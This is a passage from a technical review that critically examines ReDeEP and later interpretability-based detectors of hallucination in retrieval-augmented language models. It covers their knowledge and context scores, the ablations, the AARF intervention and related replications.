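An answer from a model with 32 layers therefore has 32 scores, each averaged over all the tokens in the answer. A hallucination often takes up only a few words, so it may barely change the average. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token answer make an unsupported claim and each scores 0.10 higher than it otherwise would. The average rises by 0.005. If a second answer has no hallucination but the other 95 tokens each score 0.006 higher, perhaps because it contains more names and numbers, its average will be higher than the first answer's.

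The companion measure, the External Context Score (ECS), is meant to capture how far the model uses the document. There is one ECS for every attention head. At the current token, the researchers find the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight. They average the final-layer vectors of these tokens and take the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector of the current token. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With $I$ for the set of selected document tokens and $x^L$ for a final-layer vector,

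$$E_{l,h}(t) = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L,\; x_t^L\Big)$$

The score for a whole answer is again the average over its tokens.

The formula uses the attention head only to select document tokens. The score doesn't depend on what the head adds to the residual stream, so two heads that select the same tokens get the same ECS even if one outputs almost nothing. A high ECS means that the answer resembles the parts of the document the head attends to. The head may have copied them, but another head may have done so instead, or the model may have recalled the same information from its weights.

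Sun and colleagues present the two scores as a way to separate stored knowledge from information in the document. They criticise earlier detectors for reading a model's hidden states, which the document has already influenced, so it's unclear how much of the detected signal comes from the weights. This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to PKS, because the feed-forward layer's input already reflects the document. ECS has the reverse problem, because its final-layer vectors include the outputs of all the feed-forward layers. Using both scores may well improve detection, but each still mixes the two sources. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are only "intuitive proxies".

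### Differences between truthful and hallucinated answers

The main analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 Meta model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. The answers analyzed came from the training portion of RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked hallucinations in answers that models wrote with a document in the prompt. The tasks are question answering, news summaries and turning structured data into prose. For each layer and head, Sun and colleagues compared the average scores of hallucinated and truthful answers.

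ECS was higher for truthful answers in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the heads' scores aren't independent. They all use the same final-layer vectors and differ only in which document tokens the heads select. Attention heads also have different functions, so if a low ECS meant that a head had failed to copy, the difference should appear mainly in heads that copy. Finding it in 98% of heads suggests the simpler explanation that truthful answers resemble their documents more closely, almost regardless of which parts of the document are compared.

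The difference tended to be larger in what the researchers call copying heads. They identified these using the matrix that links each token a head attends to with the logits the head adds. Its diagonal entries show how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit, so a large positive trace (the sum of the diagonal) suggests copying. They combined the trace with an estimate of how the matrix's eigenvalues are spread to give each head a copying score. This score had a correlation of 0.41 with the ECS difference between truthful and hallucinated answers, and of 0.46 with how strongly each head's ECS tracked the labels.

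As the appendix describes it, though, the ranking uses the absolute value of the trace. A head with a large negative trace would then also rank high as a copying head, even though it lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. Such heads exist, and the paper suggests they might be why models lose information from the document.

Sun and colleagues base this suggestion on a separate check of hallucinated answers. They divided each document into passages, found the passage that received the most attention while the model was generating the hallucination, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage could support the conflict the annotators had described. The answer was yes in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the heads usually attend to the right passage and that the model loses the information afterwards. That's plausible, but they had no control showing how often the answer would have been yes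 for a random passage from the same document.

PKS was higher in hallucinated answers, both in the later feed-forward layers and on average across all feed-forward layers. In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues make the stronger claim that it was higher "across all layers". PKS also correlated positively with the hallucination label in the later layers, and the researchers named the late layers with strong correlations "Knowledge FFNs". They concluded that these layers cause hallucinations by adding too much parametric knowledge.

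The evidence so far shows only that predictions change more in late layers when an answer contains a hallucination. It is evidence about knowledge only if one already accepts that PKS measures knowledge. The comparison also doesn't hold the prompt fixed. Hallucinated and truthful answers may come from different mixes of tasks, differ in length, or contain different kinds of words, and any of these differences could change the average. Comparing hallucinated and supported tokens within the same answer would have avoided much of this problem.

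The size of the difference is also unclear. The plot of the differences between the two groups has a scale factor of $10^7$, and a later plot of the scores has a scale factor of $10^5$ and an axis from 0.15 to 0.35. If the plotted values are the original values multiplied by these factors, a typical PKS is a few millionths. By comparison, the JSD can reach 0.693, and even the least active layer in the three-token example scored 0.007. Such small scores can still rank answers, but it is hard to judge from them how much the predictions changed.

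### Amplifying the layers tenfold

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the heads and layers they had identified have a causal role. They took the five Knowledge FFNs most closely related to hallucination, multiplied their outputs by ten, and measured the change in the model's loss on truthful answers. As a control, they did the same to the nearest feed-forward layers in adjacent blocks. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an existing answer. If it rises by 1, the model gives each token, on geometric average, about 37% of its previous probability.

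Sun and colleagues found that the loss changed more when they amplified the Knowledge FFNs than when they amplified the neighbouring layers. Replacing the attention scores of the top 32 copying heads with random noise also had a larger effect than doing the same to other heads in the same layers. They call both differences significant in the main text but give no figures or statistical test there. They take the results as validation of a causal link between these components and hallucination.

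The control rules out the simplest objection, that amplifying any late layer tenfold would do equal damage. It is still unclear why amplifying the Knowledge FFNs does more damage. A feed-forward layer adjusts the model's prediction for grammar, word frequency and topic as well as facts, and this intervention multiplies all of these adjustments by ten.

Amplifying a layer's output also makes everything else in the residual stream relatively weaker. Suppose the output is a fifth as long as the vector already in the stream and perpendicular to it. After the model rescales the sum to length 1, the component along the original vector is normally 0.98. With the output amplified tenfold, it falls to 0.45. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training. The loss on a truthful answer would probably rise a good deal even if the layer's output only adjusted punctuation.

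The way the researchers selected the layers makes this explanation more likely. PKS is large where a layer changes the prediction a lot, so layers whose PKS varies strongly between answers may also tend to have large outputs. Multiplying a large output by ten does more damage than multiplying a small one by ten. The neighbouring layers used as controls are at a similar depth but may have smaller outputs. Even the match in depth is imperfect if the five selected layers are next to each other at the end of the network, because the nearest available controls all come earlier.

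Measuring the loss on hallucinated answers as well would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If the amplified layers supply the stored content that caused the hallucinations, amplifying them should make the hallucinated answers more likely, or at least lower their probability less than that of the truthful ones. If the intervention mostly disrupts the model, the loss should rise for both. Reading the model's output would also help, because a higher loss on "Madrid" in the Colosseum example is compatible with both explanations. A change from "Madrid" to "Rome" would suggest that the layers add stored knowledge, while a change to an unrelated word would suggest damage.

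I think the experiment shows that these five layers strongly influence whether the model can reproduce a truthful answer, but not that their ordinary activity causes hallucinations.

### When the model can answer without the document

Sun and colleagues also examined cases where the model could have given the right answer from memory. They took the prompts with truthful answers, removed the documents and had the model answer again. GPT-4o compared each new answer with the original truthful one, and the matches formed a "known" group. ECS was higher and PKS was lower in this group than in the hallucinated answers.

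ReDeEP interprets this result as support for its account, since feed-forward layers add less parametric knowledge when the model answers correctly. But the weights demonstrably contain the answer in these cases, so if PKS measured how much stored knowledge enters the computation, one might expect it to be high.

The result is easier to explain if PKS measures disagreement between a layer's output and the prediction so far. In the three-token example, the layer that reinforced the answer that was already most likely had a PKS close to zero. When the document and the weights agree, the attention heads may have already made the right answer the most likely one before the feed-forward layer recalls it. If the weights favour another answer, or no particular answer, the same layer can change the prediction more.

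It is difficult to conclude more from this comparison because the known group consists entirely of truthful answers, so it should differ from the hallucinated group in the same direction as truthful answers in general. To isolate the effect of knowing the answer, one would compare truthful answers that the model can give without the document with truthful answers that it can't. The figure's caption also describes the hallucinated group as cases where the model doesn't know the answer, but the procedure in the appendix tests the model's knowledge only on the truthful group.

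The groups probably also differ in their tasks. A model can answer many general questions without a document, but it can hardly summarise a news article it hasn't seen. The known group therefore probably contains mostly questions, while the hallucinated group includes summaries and descriptions of structured data.

*LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of what a model's internal states reveal about whether its answers are correct, interprets the same score differently. It assumes that a model should be more confident in an answer when it uses more parametric knowledge, and it measures that use with PKS. This doesn't strictly contradict ReDeEP, because a model can be confident and wrong. But a high PKS would be a reason to trust an answer under *LLM Microscope*'s interpretation and to distrust it under ReDeEP's, and neither interpretation follows from the formula.

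### The detector and its ablation

ReDeEP is also the name of the hallucination detector that Sun and colleagues built from the two scores. For each token, it adds up PKS over a chosen set $F$ of feed-forward layers and subtracts ECS over a chosen set $A$ of copying heads:

$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_l(t) \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_{l,h}(t)$$

An answer's hallucination score is its average $H(t)$. The paper calls this method a regression, but $\alpha$ is 1 in every reported setting and $\beta$ takes round values between 0.1 and 1.8. It is closer to a weighted difference, and the researchers tuned the weight and the sets on validation data. They presumably also rescaled the scores, because a PKS of a few millionths would otherwise have almost no effect next to an ECS of around 0.2.

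A second version of the detector divides the document and the answer into passages and uses attention to match each passage of the answer with one from the document. A separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors that reflect its meaning, then measures how similar the two passages are. The language model's own states only determine which passages to compare, so ECS in this version is mostly a comparison of two texts. PKS changes little, except that the detector averages it within each passage before averaging across passages.

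The researchers tested both versions on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a smaller dataset with accurate documents whose tasks include summarising, answering questions and extracting information. RAGTruth had no labels for Llama-3-8B, and Dolly had none for some models, so three annotators with graduate-level qualifications added the missing labels. The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen truthful one, which would be 0.5 if the detector were guessing.

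On RAGTruth, the better version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B, 0.824 for Llama-2-13B and 0.752 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing methods reached 0.729, 0.809 and 0.709, so the improvement is fairly small for the Llama-2 models. Four of the competing methods, including perplexity, have identical results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B to four decimal places on both datasets, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had run them separately on each model's answers.

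We learn more about PKS from the ablation, in which Sun and colleagues used each score alone. The table gives the AUROC for each setup and the number of feed-forward layers in the full detector.

| Dataset and version | Model | Feed-forward layers used | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, token | Llama-2-7B | 10 of 32 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| RAGTruth, token | Llama-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
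| RAGTruth, token | Llama-3-8B | 30 of 32 | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama-2-7B | 4 of 32 | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama-2-13B | 3 of 40 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, chunk | Llama-3-8B | 5 of 32 | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| Dolly, token | Llama-2-7B | 3 of 32 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.688 |
| Dolly, token | Llama-2-13B | 5 of 40 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.723 |
| Dolly, token | Llama-3-8B | 1 of 32 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.670 |
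| Dolly, chunk | Llama-2-7B | 3 of 32 | 0.638 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Dolly, chunk | Llama-2-13B | 3 of 40 | 0.679 | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| Dolly, chunk | Llama-3-8B | 1 of 32 | 0.733 | 0.617 | 0.735 |

PKS alone is better than guessing in all twelve setups, so it carries some information about hallucinations. But on RAGTruth, ECS alone always does better. In the token version, adding PKS to ECS raises the AUROC by only 0.009 to 0.019, so most of that detector's performance comes from how closely the answer resembles the document.

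PKS contributes more in the chunk version. For Llama-2-13B, it raises the AUROC by about 0.10 on both datasets, which suggests that it detects errors that comparing texts misses. For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, PKS outperforms ECS, the reverse of the usual order. In the chunk version, PKS alone reaches 0.733 using a single feed-forward layer, while ECS alone reaches 0.617, and combining them adds almost nothing to PKS.

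Dolly is small, so this result may be partly due to chance. The paper's later comparison of generated answers uses 450 examples from RAGTruth and 100 from Dolly. If the detection tests were about the same size and roughly half the answers were hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.02 on RAGTruth and 0.05 on Dolly. The advantage of PKS over ECS in this one case is large enough to take seriously, but it remains uncertain.

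Sun and colleagues argue that the two scores work better together because combining them removes confounding between stored knowledge and the document. But combining two imperfect predictors usually helps when they make somewhat different mistakes, whatever they measure. The ablation results would look much the same if PKS tracked uncertainty, or the share of names and numbers in an answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025), a later detector built on the same framework, still distinguishes stored knowledge from the document and adds a measure of uncertainty about meaning.

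### Thirty layers out of thirty-two

The detector uses so many layers that it is hard to reconcile with the claim that hallucinations come from Knowledge FFNs late in the network. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the token version adds up PKS over the 30 highest-ranked feed-forward layers. The model has only 32, so these must include at least 14 of the first 16. The sum therefore measures how much the prediction changes over almost the whole depth of the network, including early layers where the logit lens is least reliable.

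PKS also had nearly its worst results here. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.610, and its correlation with the hallucination label was 0.109, which explains about 1% of the variance in the labels. For the same model on Dolly, the tuning procedure selected one layer instead of 30. If Llama-3-8B had a fixed group of layers that inject stored knowledge, one would expect the layers selected on the two datasets to agree more closely.

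Alternatively, the number of layers may have made little difference. The chunk version used five layers on the same RAGTruth data and had an AUROC of 0.608 with PKS alone, practically the same as with 30 layers. The tuning could therefore have settled on 30 more or less by accident. If so, the choice of layers neither conflicts with late localisation nor supports it. The evidence for localisation comes mainly from the plots for Llama-2-7B.

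Later researchers have nevertheless used the idea in their own work. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that work together, computes PKS only in the last 10% of layers (the last four in a 32-layer model), on the grounds that factual knowledge is mostly in later feed-forward layers. The paper still interprets a high score as reliance on memorised information. However, causal tracing had located recall at the subject of the question, in layers well before the last few, so this score would not measure it directly.

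### Changing the model's answers with AARF

Sun and colleagues also used the detector to intervene during generation, without changing the model's weights. Their method, Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF), computes the hallucination score for each token as the model generates it. If the score exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by a number above 1 and those of the Knowledge FFNs by a number below 1. These factors were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly.

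This is a better test than tenfold amplification in one respect, because it reduces the suspected cause and checks whether the answers improve. GPT-4o compared each AARF answer with the answer from the unmodified model and judged which was more truthful given the document. Sun and colleagues report these counts:

| Dataset | Model | AARF better | Tie | AARF worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 155 | 185 | 110 |
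| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 160 | 178 | 112 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 170 | 183 | 97 |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7B | 28 | 54 | 18 |
| Dolly | Llama-2-13B | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| Dolly | Llama-3-8B | 19 | 66 | 15 |

AARF won more comparisons than it lost in every row. On RAGTruth, it won 34% to 38% and lost 22% to 25%. With 450 examples per model, these differences are unlikely to be chance. On Dolly, only the result for Llama-2-13B is clear, and the 19 wins against 15 losses for Llama-3-8B could easily be chance. AARF also made the answer worse fairly often, so it is at best a modest improvement on average.

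The judging procedure may have favoured AARF somewhat. The prompt for GPT-4o labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline" and always put the AARF answer first. Language models used as judges can be sensitive to order and labels, so evaluators usually hide the names and repeat each comparison with the order reversed. GPT-4o also judged only truthfulness, so an answer that left out half the requested information could still win by making fewer claims.

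It is also unclear which layers AARF changed. The formulas use the same set $F$ for the detector and the intervention. Taken literally, AARF cut 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers in Llama-3-8B to a fifth of their normal output whenever it flagged a token on RAGTruth. This would probably disrupt the text badly, yet AARF has its best record with this model and dataset, so the researchers may have used a smaller set for the intervention.

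Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show that the feed-forward layers contributed to the errors, because AARF changes the attention heads and the feed-forward layers at the same time. Making the copying heads five times stronger should pull answers towards the document either way. Running AARF with only the heads changed, and again with only the feed-forward layers changed, would show how much each contributes.

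## The score on other models, citations and injected documents

Sun and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers change the prediction more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones, but they tested only Llama models. Other researchers have since computed PKS, or a replacement for it, on Qwen and Mistral models and on new tasks. The correlation also appeared in a small Qwen model. A related measure showed the opposite for citations, where feed-forward activity was higher when the model cited the right document.

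### A replication on a small Qwen model

The closest replication is *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters, questions about companies' financial reports, with the relevant extract in the prompt. LettuceDetect, a hallucination detector, marked unsupported passages in the answers, and two larger language models also judged each answer. The researchers kept the 1,852 answers on which at least one of these models agreed with LettuceDetect.

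As in Llama-2, PKS in the later layers was higher for hallucinated answers. Tan and colleagues describe the values in their plot as positive in nearly every layer except the last. A JSD can't be negative, so they presumably plotted the difference between hallucinated and truthful answers. If so, the last layer changed the prediction at least as much in truthful answers as in hallucinated ones. ECS was lower for hallucinated answers in every attention head.

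ReDeEP found that in Llama-2, the link between ECS and hallucination was stronger in heads that copy tokens from the document. Tan and colleagues found no such relationship in Qwen3-0.6B, although they used a simpler copying score. Their result fits the suspicion that ECS mostly reflects how closely an answer resembles the document, regardless of which heads select the passages.

The researchers had no group of copying heads to focus on, so they started with the scores from every head and layer. Each sentence of an answer had one ECS for each of the 448 heads and one PKS for each of the 28 layers, or 476 features in total, and they kept 341 after removing near-duplicates. They trained four kinds of classifier on 7,799 sentences, of which 3,393 were labeled as hallucinated. The best was a support vector classifier, with an F1 of 76.6% on held-out sentences. F1 combines precision (the share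 of flagged items that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated items that are flagged).

For whole answers, the researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if the classifier flagged any sentence in it. They compared this with language models that they asked directly whether the answer was faithful, and with three evaluation tools that ran on GPT-4.1. The table gives a selection of the F1 scores, in percent:

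| Detector | Answers by Qwen3-0.6B | Answers by GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 55.9 |
| RAGAS | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| RefChecker | 75.9 | 20.6 |
| Classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's scores | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| TruLens | 67.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked directly | 31.5 | 44.8 |

The classifier, which is built on a small model, catches most hallucinated answers but also flags many truthful ones. For Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, the published precision and recall are consistent with it catching 115 of 128 hallucinated answers and flagging 65 truthful ones. The paper doesn't give the number of truthful answers in this test. If there were 86 or fewer, flagging every answer would have given a higher F1.

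The result for GPT-4.1 mini is more convincing. The figures are consistent with 78 of 83 hallucinations being caught, with 46 false alarms. TruLens's false alarms imply at least 83 truthful answers, so flagging every answer would have scored at most 66.7%.

The comparison with GPT-5 and the other language models also favours the classifier somewhat. The classifier's training labels came mainly from LettuceDetect, and the researchers labelled the test answers in nearly the same way. The classifier could therefore score well by reproducing LettuceDetect's labels, even where they are wrong.

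These results don't show how much PKS contributed, because it supplied only 28 of the 476 original features and Tan and colleagues did not test a classifier without it. The evidence that PKS itself carries over to Qwen is the correlation in the later layers.

### Scoring text that another model wrote

Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on Qwen3-0.6B's answers and then applied it to answers by GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are not public. They ran the extract, the question and the finished answer through Qwen3-0.6B and recorded its internal states at each token. The resulting PKS uses no data from inside GPT-4.1 mini. It measures how much Qwen's feed-forward layers changed Qwen's predictions as it processed GPT-4.1 mini's answer.

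The researchers argue that this works because a grounded answer should depend more on the document than on stored knowledge, whichever model reads it. But ReDeEP explains hallucination by how the model produced the answer. Suppose GPT-4.1 mini recalls an outdated revenue figure from its training data. Qwen3-0.6B may never have learned that figure. Its feed-forward layers might still change the prediction a lot around that point, perhaps because the extract makes a different number likely, but they can't be the source of the outdated figure.

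A small model's score can therefore show that, by that model's estimate, a passage fits poorly with the document. This helps screen answers from closed models, but it doesn't show whether the larger model relied on recall from its weights.

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) tested the same idea more widely, with a different pair of scores. It used six models, including Qwen3-4B and a Llama 4 model, to judge RAGTruth answers written by seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama-2-7B detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. If such scores reflected recall by the model that wrote the answer, we would expect that model's internal states to give better detection. They didn't here, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect something about the text and its relation to the document.

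### Measuring uncertainty about meaning instead

Like ReDeEP, several detectors subtract a score for the document from a score for the weights, but they compute the two scores differently. In *SEReDeEP*, Lei Wang objects that PKS depends on wording. A layer that moves probability from "large" to "big" changes the token distribution without changing the answer's meaning, and two answers with the same meaning can get quite different hallucination scores.

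Wang's alternative uses semantic entropy. To compute it, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy of the distribution over groups. If ten sampled answers all mean "Rome", the semantic entropy is zero, however the model phrases them. If five mean "Rome" and five mean "Madrid", it is $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

Sampling many answers is slow, so Wang trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal state and predicts whether semantic entropy is high or low. With $s$ for the probe's output, the new score for a feed-forward layer is

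$$\big|\,s(x_{\text{post}}) - s(x_{\text{mid}})\,\big|$$

This removes the dependence on synonyms but changes what the score can detect. Suppose a layer turns a confident "Madrid" into an equally confident "Rome". The model's uncertainty about the meaning is the same before and after, so the score could be close to zero for the kind of override that ReDeEP was designed to detect. The score also takes an absolute value, so a layer that makes the model more certain gets the same score as one that makes it less certain by the same amount.

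The new score still correlated positively with hallucination in most layers of a Llama 3 model. For detection, Wang used between 2 and 15 feed-forward layers, all after the ninth, and chose a different set for almost every combination of model and dataset. Used alone, the feed-forward score had a lower AUROC than the document score in five of the six combinations.

Wang also set the outputs of eight randomly chosen feed-forward layers to zero and found that the hallucination scores fell, which he takes as evidence that the scores measure the use of internal knowledge. But a layer that outputs zero leaves the residual stream unchanged, so its score is zero by definition. If the detector's sum includes a zeroed layer, some of the fall follows from the formula.

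### How late the final answer appears

Yeh and colleagues object that ReDeEP's users have to choose layers and heads for each model and dataset. They also argue that Sun and colleagues showed that ReDeEP's scores are related to hallucination, but not that the scores measure the model's use of the document or its weights.

LUMINA avoids having to choose layers by using nearly all of them. To measure the document's effect, it runs the model twice, once with the retrieved text and once with unrelated text, and measures how far apart the two next-token distributions are. It counts a shift between tokens with similar embeddings as small. This tests whether the document affects the prediction, because the document is what changes between the runs.

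For internal knowledge, LUMINA tracks the token that ends up as the model's top prediction. Let $p_l$ be that token's probability under the logit lens after block $l$, $p_L$ its probability in the final output, and $H_l$ the entropy of the lens's distribution after block $l$. Yeh and colleagues define the information processing rate as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\; 1\}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

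The numerator is large if the token reaches its final probability late. Suppose a model with four blocks gives "Rome" a final probability of 0.80. If the lens gives it probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80 after the first three blocks, the numerator is $0.875 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.375$. If the probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, the numerator is $0.975 + 1.875 + 2.25 = 5.1$. If the entropy is 2 after every block, the denominator is 3 in both cases, so the rates are about 0.46 and 1.7.

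Yeh and colleagues reason that if the answer appears late, the model has added more information, which they attribute to the weights. But the lens readings come after whole blocks, which include attention. If a head in the third block copies "Madrid" from the document, "Madrid" also appears late and the rate is high. The score therefore doesn't distinguish recall from copying, whereas PKS at least isolates the feed-forward layer.

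The rate also depends directly on uncertainty. Doubling the entropy after every block halves the denominator and doubles the score, even if the chosen token follows the same path. In an ablation, the entropy part alone gave a higher AUROC than the layer-by-layer part alone in all four models.

Yeh and colleagues tested two predictions to check that $R$ measures what they intended. The rate should be higher when the document is removed, because the model has to answer from its weights. It should also be higher when the model turns structured data into prose than when it summarises an article. Both predictions held in all four models, with $p < 0.001$.

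The tests used more than 65,000 tokens, however, so even small differences would be statistically significant. The reported $t$-statistics of 91 to 109 for removing the document correspond to a difference of at most about 0.4 standard deviations. For the comparison between tasks, the difference is closer to 0.1 if the two groups were of similar size.

Removing the document is a sensible check, but it doesn't separate recall from uncertainty. The test was paired, apparently using the same answer text with and without the document. A sentence closely based on a document is harder to predict without it, which could delay the final prediction even if the model recalled nothing relevant.

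The table compares the AUROC of both methods with that of ReDeEP, which each group ran for itself:

| Dataset | Model | ReDeEP, run by Wang | SEReDeEP | ReDeEP, run by Yeh and colleagues | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | – | – | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | – | – | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.762 | 0.769 |
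| RAGTruth | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.784 | – | – |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | – | – | 0.677 | 0.915 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-13B | – | – | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| HalluRAG | Llama 3 | 0.762 | 0.763 | – | – |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.990 |
| HalluRAG | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.693 | 0.712 | – | – |

SEReDeEP's advantage over ReDeEP is at most 0.025. Wang's accuracy table shows gains of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in five cases and a loss of 1.2 in the sixth, although Wang claims gains of more than 3%. The two papers' figures for ReDeEP differ by as much as 0.08 for the same dataset and nominally the same model, more than three times SEReDeEP's largest gain.

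LUMINA's advantage over ReDeEP on RAGTruth is modest, and it does slightly worse on Llama 3. Its advantage is much larger on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. But the precision figures imply that each of the three models had only 79 test answers, of which 20, 12 and 10 respectively were hallucinated. With so few, ReDeEP's AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so LUMINA is probably better, but it's hard to tell by how much. Average token entropy, which doesn't require reading intermediate layers, also outperformed ReDeEP on HalluRAG for all three models.

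Like ReDeEP, LUMINA can miss a short error in a mostly faithful answer. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 hallucinations that LUMINA missed on RAGTruth. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the misses to summaries that mostly followed the document.

### Correct citations and the force of the feed-forward layer

A model can state a true fact and still cite the wrong document. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 retrieved documents. After each statement, the model added a marker such as "[Source: 1]". The researchers measured the model's internal state at the digit and called the citation hallucinated if the document with that number did not support the statement.

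A larger Llama model judged whether each citation was correct, and its judgements agreed reasonably well with human assessors' on a sample of 100. The dataset contained 208 correct and 93 hallucinated citations by Llama-3.2-3B, and 465 correct and 107 hallucinated ones by Llama-3.1-8B.

FACTUM uses four scores:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contextual Alignment Score (CAS) | Cosine similarity between the citation token's final-layer vector and the average of the document tokens' final-layer vectors, weighted by a head's attention |
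| Beginning-of-Sentence Attention Score (BAS) | Share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the input |
| Parametric Force Score (PFS) | Length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream |
| Pathway Alignment Score (PAS) | Cosine similarity between the vectors that the attention layer and the feed-forward layer add |

CAS is closely related to ECS. BAS concerns how attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Dassen and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine information over long texts.

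PFS replaces PKS, because Dassen and colleagues consider the logit lens unreliable. In the notation used so far,

$$\text{PFS} = \lVert x_{\text{post}} - x_{\text{mid}} \rVert_2$$

PFS differs from PKS, and the two can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose the residual stream is the two-dimensional vector $(3, 4)$, with length 5. A layer that adds $(6, 8)$ has a PFS of 10, but the vector still points the same way, so PKS is zero. A layer that adds $(1.6, -1.2)$ has a PFS of only 2, but it turns the vector by about 22 degrees and may well change the prediction. PFS doesn't depend on whether any particular token becomes more likely, or on how long the residual stream already is.

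Correct citations had higher PFS and BAS than hallucinated ones in both models. The PFS result covers all layers of the 3B model, but only the quarter of the 8B model's layers whose scores correlated best with the labels. Dassen and colleagues conclude that a strong feed-forward contribution can be constructive, because the model uses its stored knowledge to corroborate the text it is given.

This interpretation calls for caution because the researchers computed several summaries of each score across layers, including its slope, and kept whichever best predicted the labels. "Higher PFS" could therefore mean that the force rises more steeply with depth, not that it is higher on average.

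It is also unclear what stored knowledge would contribute at a citation digit. The model may have learned in training that the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg, but its weights can't contain the fact that the document stating this is number 1 in the prompt. Knowing the dose might help indirectly, by corroborating the document's claim. It is also possible that attention has already copied the relevant information and the feed-forward layers only turn it into a confident prediction of the digit.

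Dassen and colleagues interpret high feed-forward force in two ways. In their example of a model that gives the correct dose but cites a document with a different one, they attribute the high force to memory overriding the document. In correct citations, they read high force as corroboration, so PFS alone evidently doesn't distinguish overriding from corroboration.

The models also differed in how the two kinds of layer combined. In the 3B model, attention and feed-forward outputs were more aligned for correct citations. In the 8B model, PAS was lower for correct citations when calculated with the features selected for logistic regression, but higher with those selected for the other two classifiers. Dassen and colleagues suggest that larger models use the two kinds of layer in a more specialised way, but the evidence for this is limited to two models and the features selected for one of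 three classifiers.

As a detector, FACTUM with logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.715 on the 3B model and 0.737 on the 8B model. The baseline, ECS and PKS together, reached 0.668 and 0.536. The headline improvement of 37.5% comes from the 8B model, where the baseline was barely better than guessing. With another classifier on that model, the baseline reached 0.613 and FACTUM 0.736, an improvement of about 20%.

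These results don't directly contradict ReDeEP's, because the task, tokens and measure are all different. Dassen and colleagues also don't report whether PKS itself was higher or lower for correct citations. But they do show that one can't assume more feed-forward activity means a less faithful answer.

### Adding knowledge to the weights on purpose

None of the studies so far had an independent measure of how much stored knowledge went into an answer. Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, came closer to controlling that amount. For each document, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of removable extra weights, on the document, a rewritten version and three questions with answers. The adapters changed only the feed-forward layers. With an adapter attached, the model could answer without a document in the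 prompt.

To make sure the models didn't already know the answers, the researchers collected 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training data ended, and had Qwen2.5-32B write 600 questions about them. They supplied the right passages directly, so errors in retrieval played no part. The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent:

| Model | No document | Adapter only | Document in the prompt | Document and adapter |
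|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

In the smaller Qwen model, attaching the adapter raised the average PKS across layers, both with and without the document in the prompt. Most of the increase was in the late layers. Answers generated with only the adapter had a higher average PKS than answers generated with only the document in the prompt.

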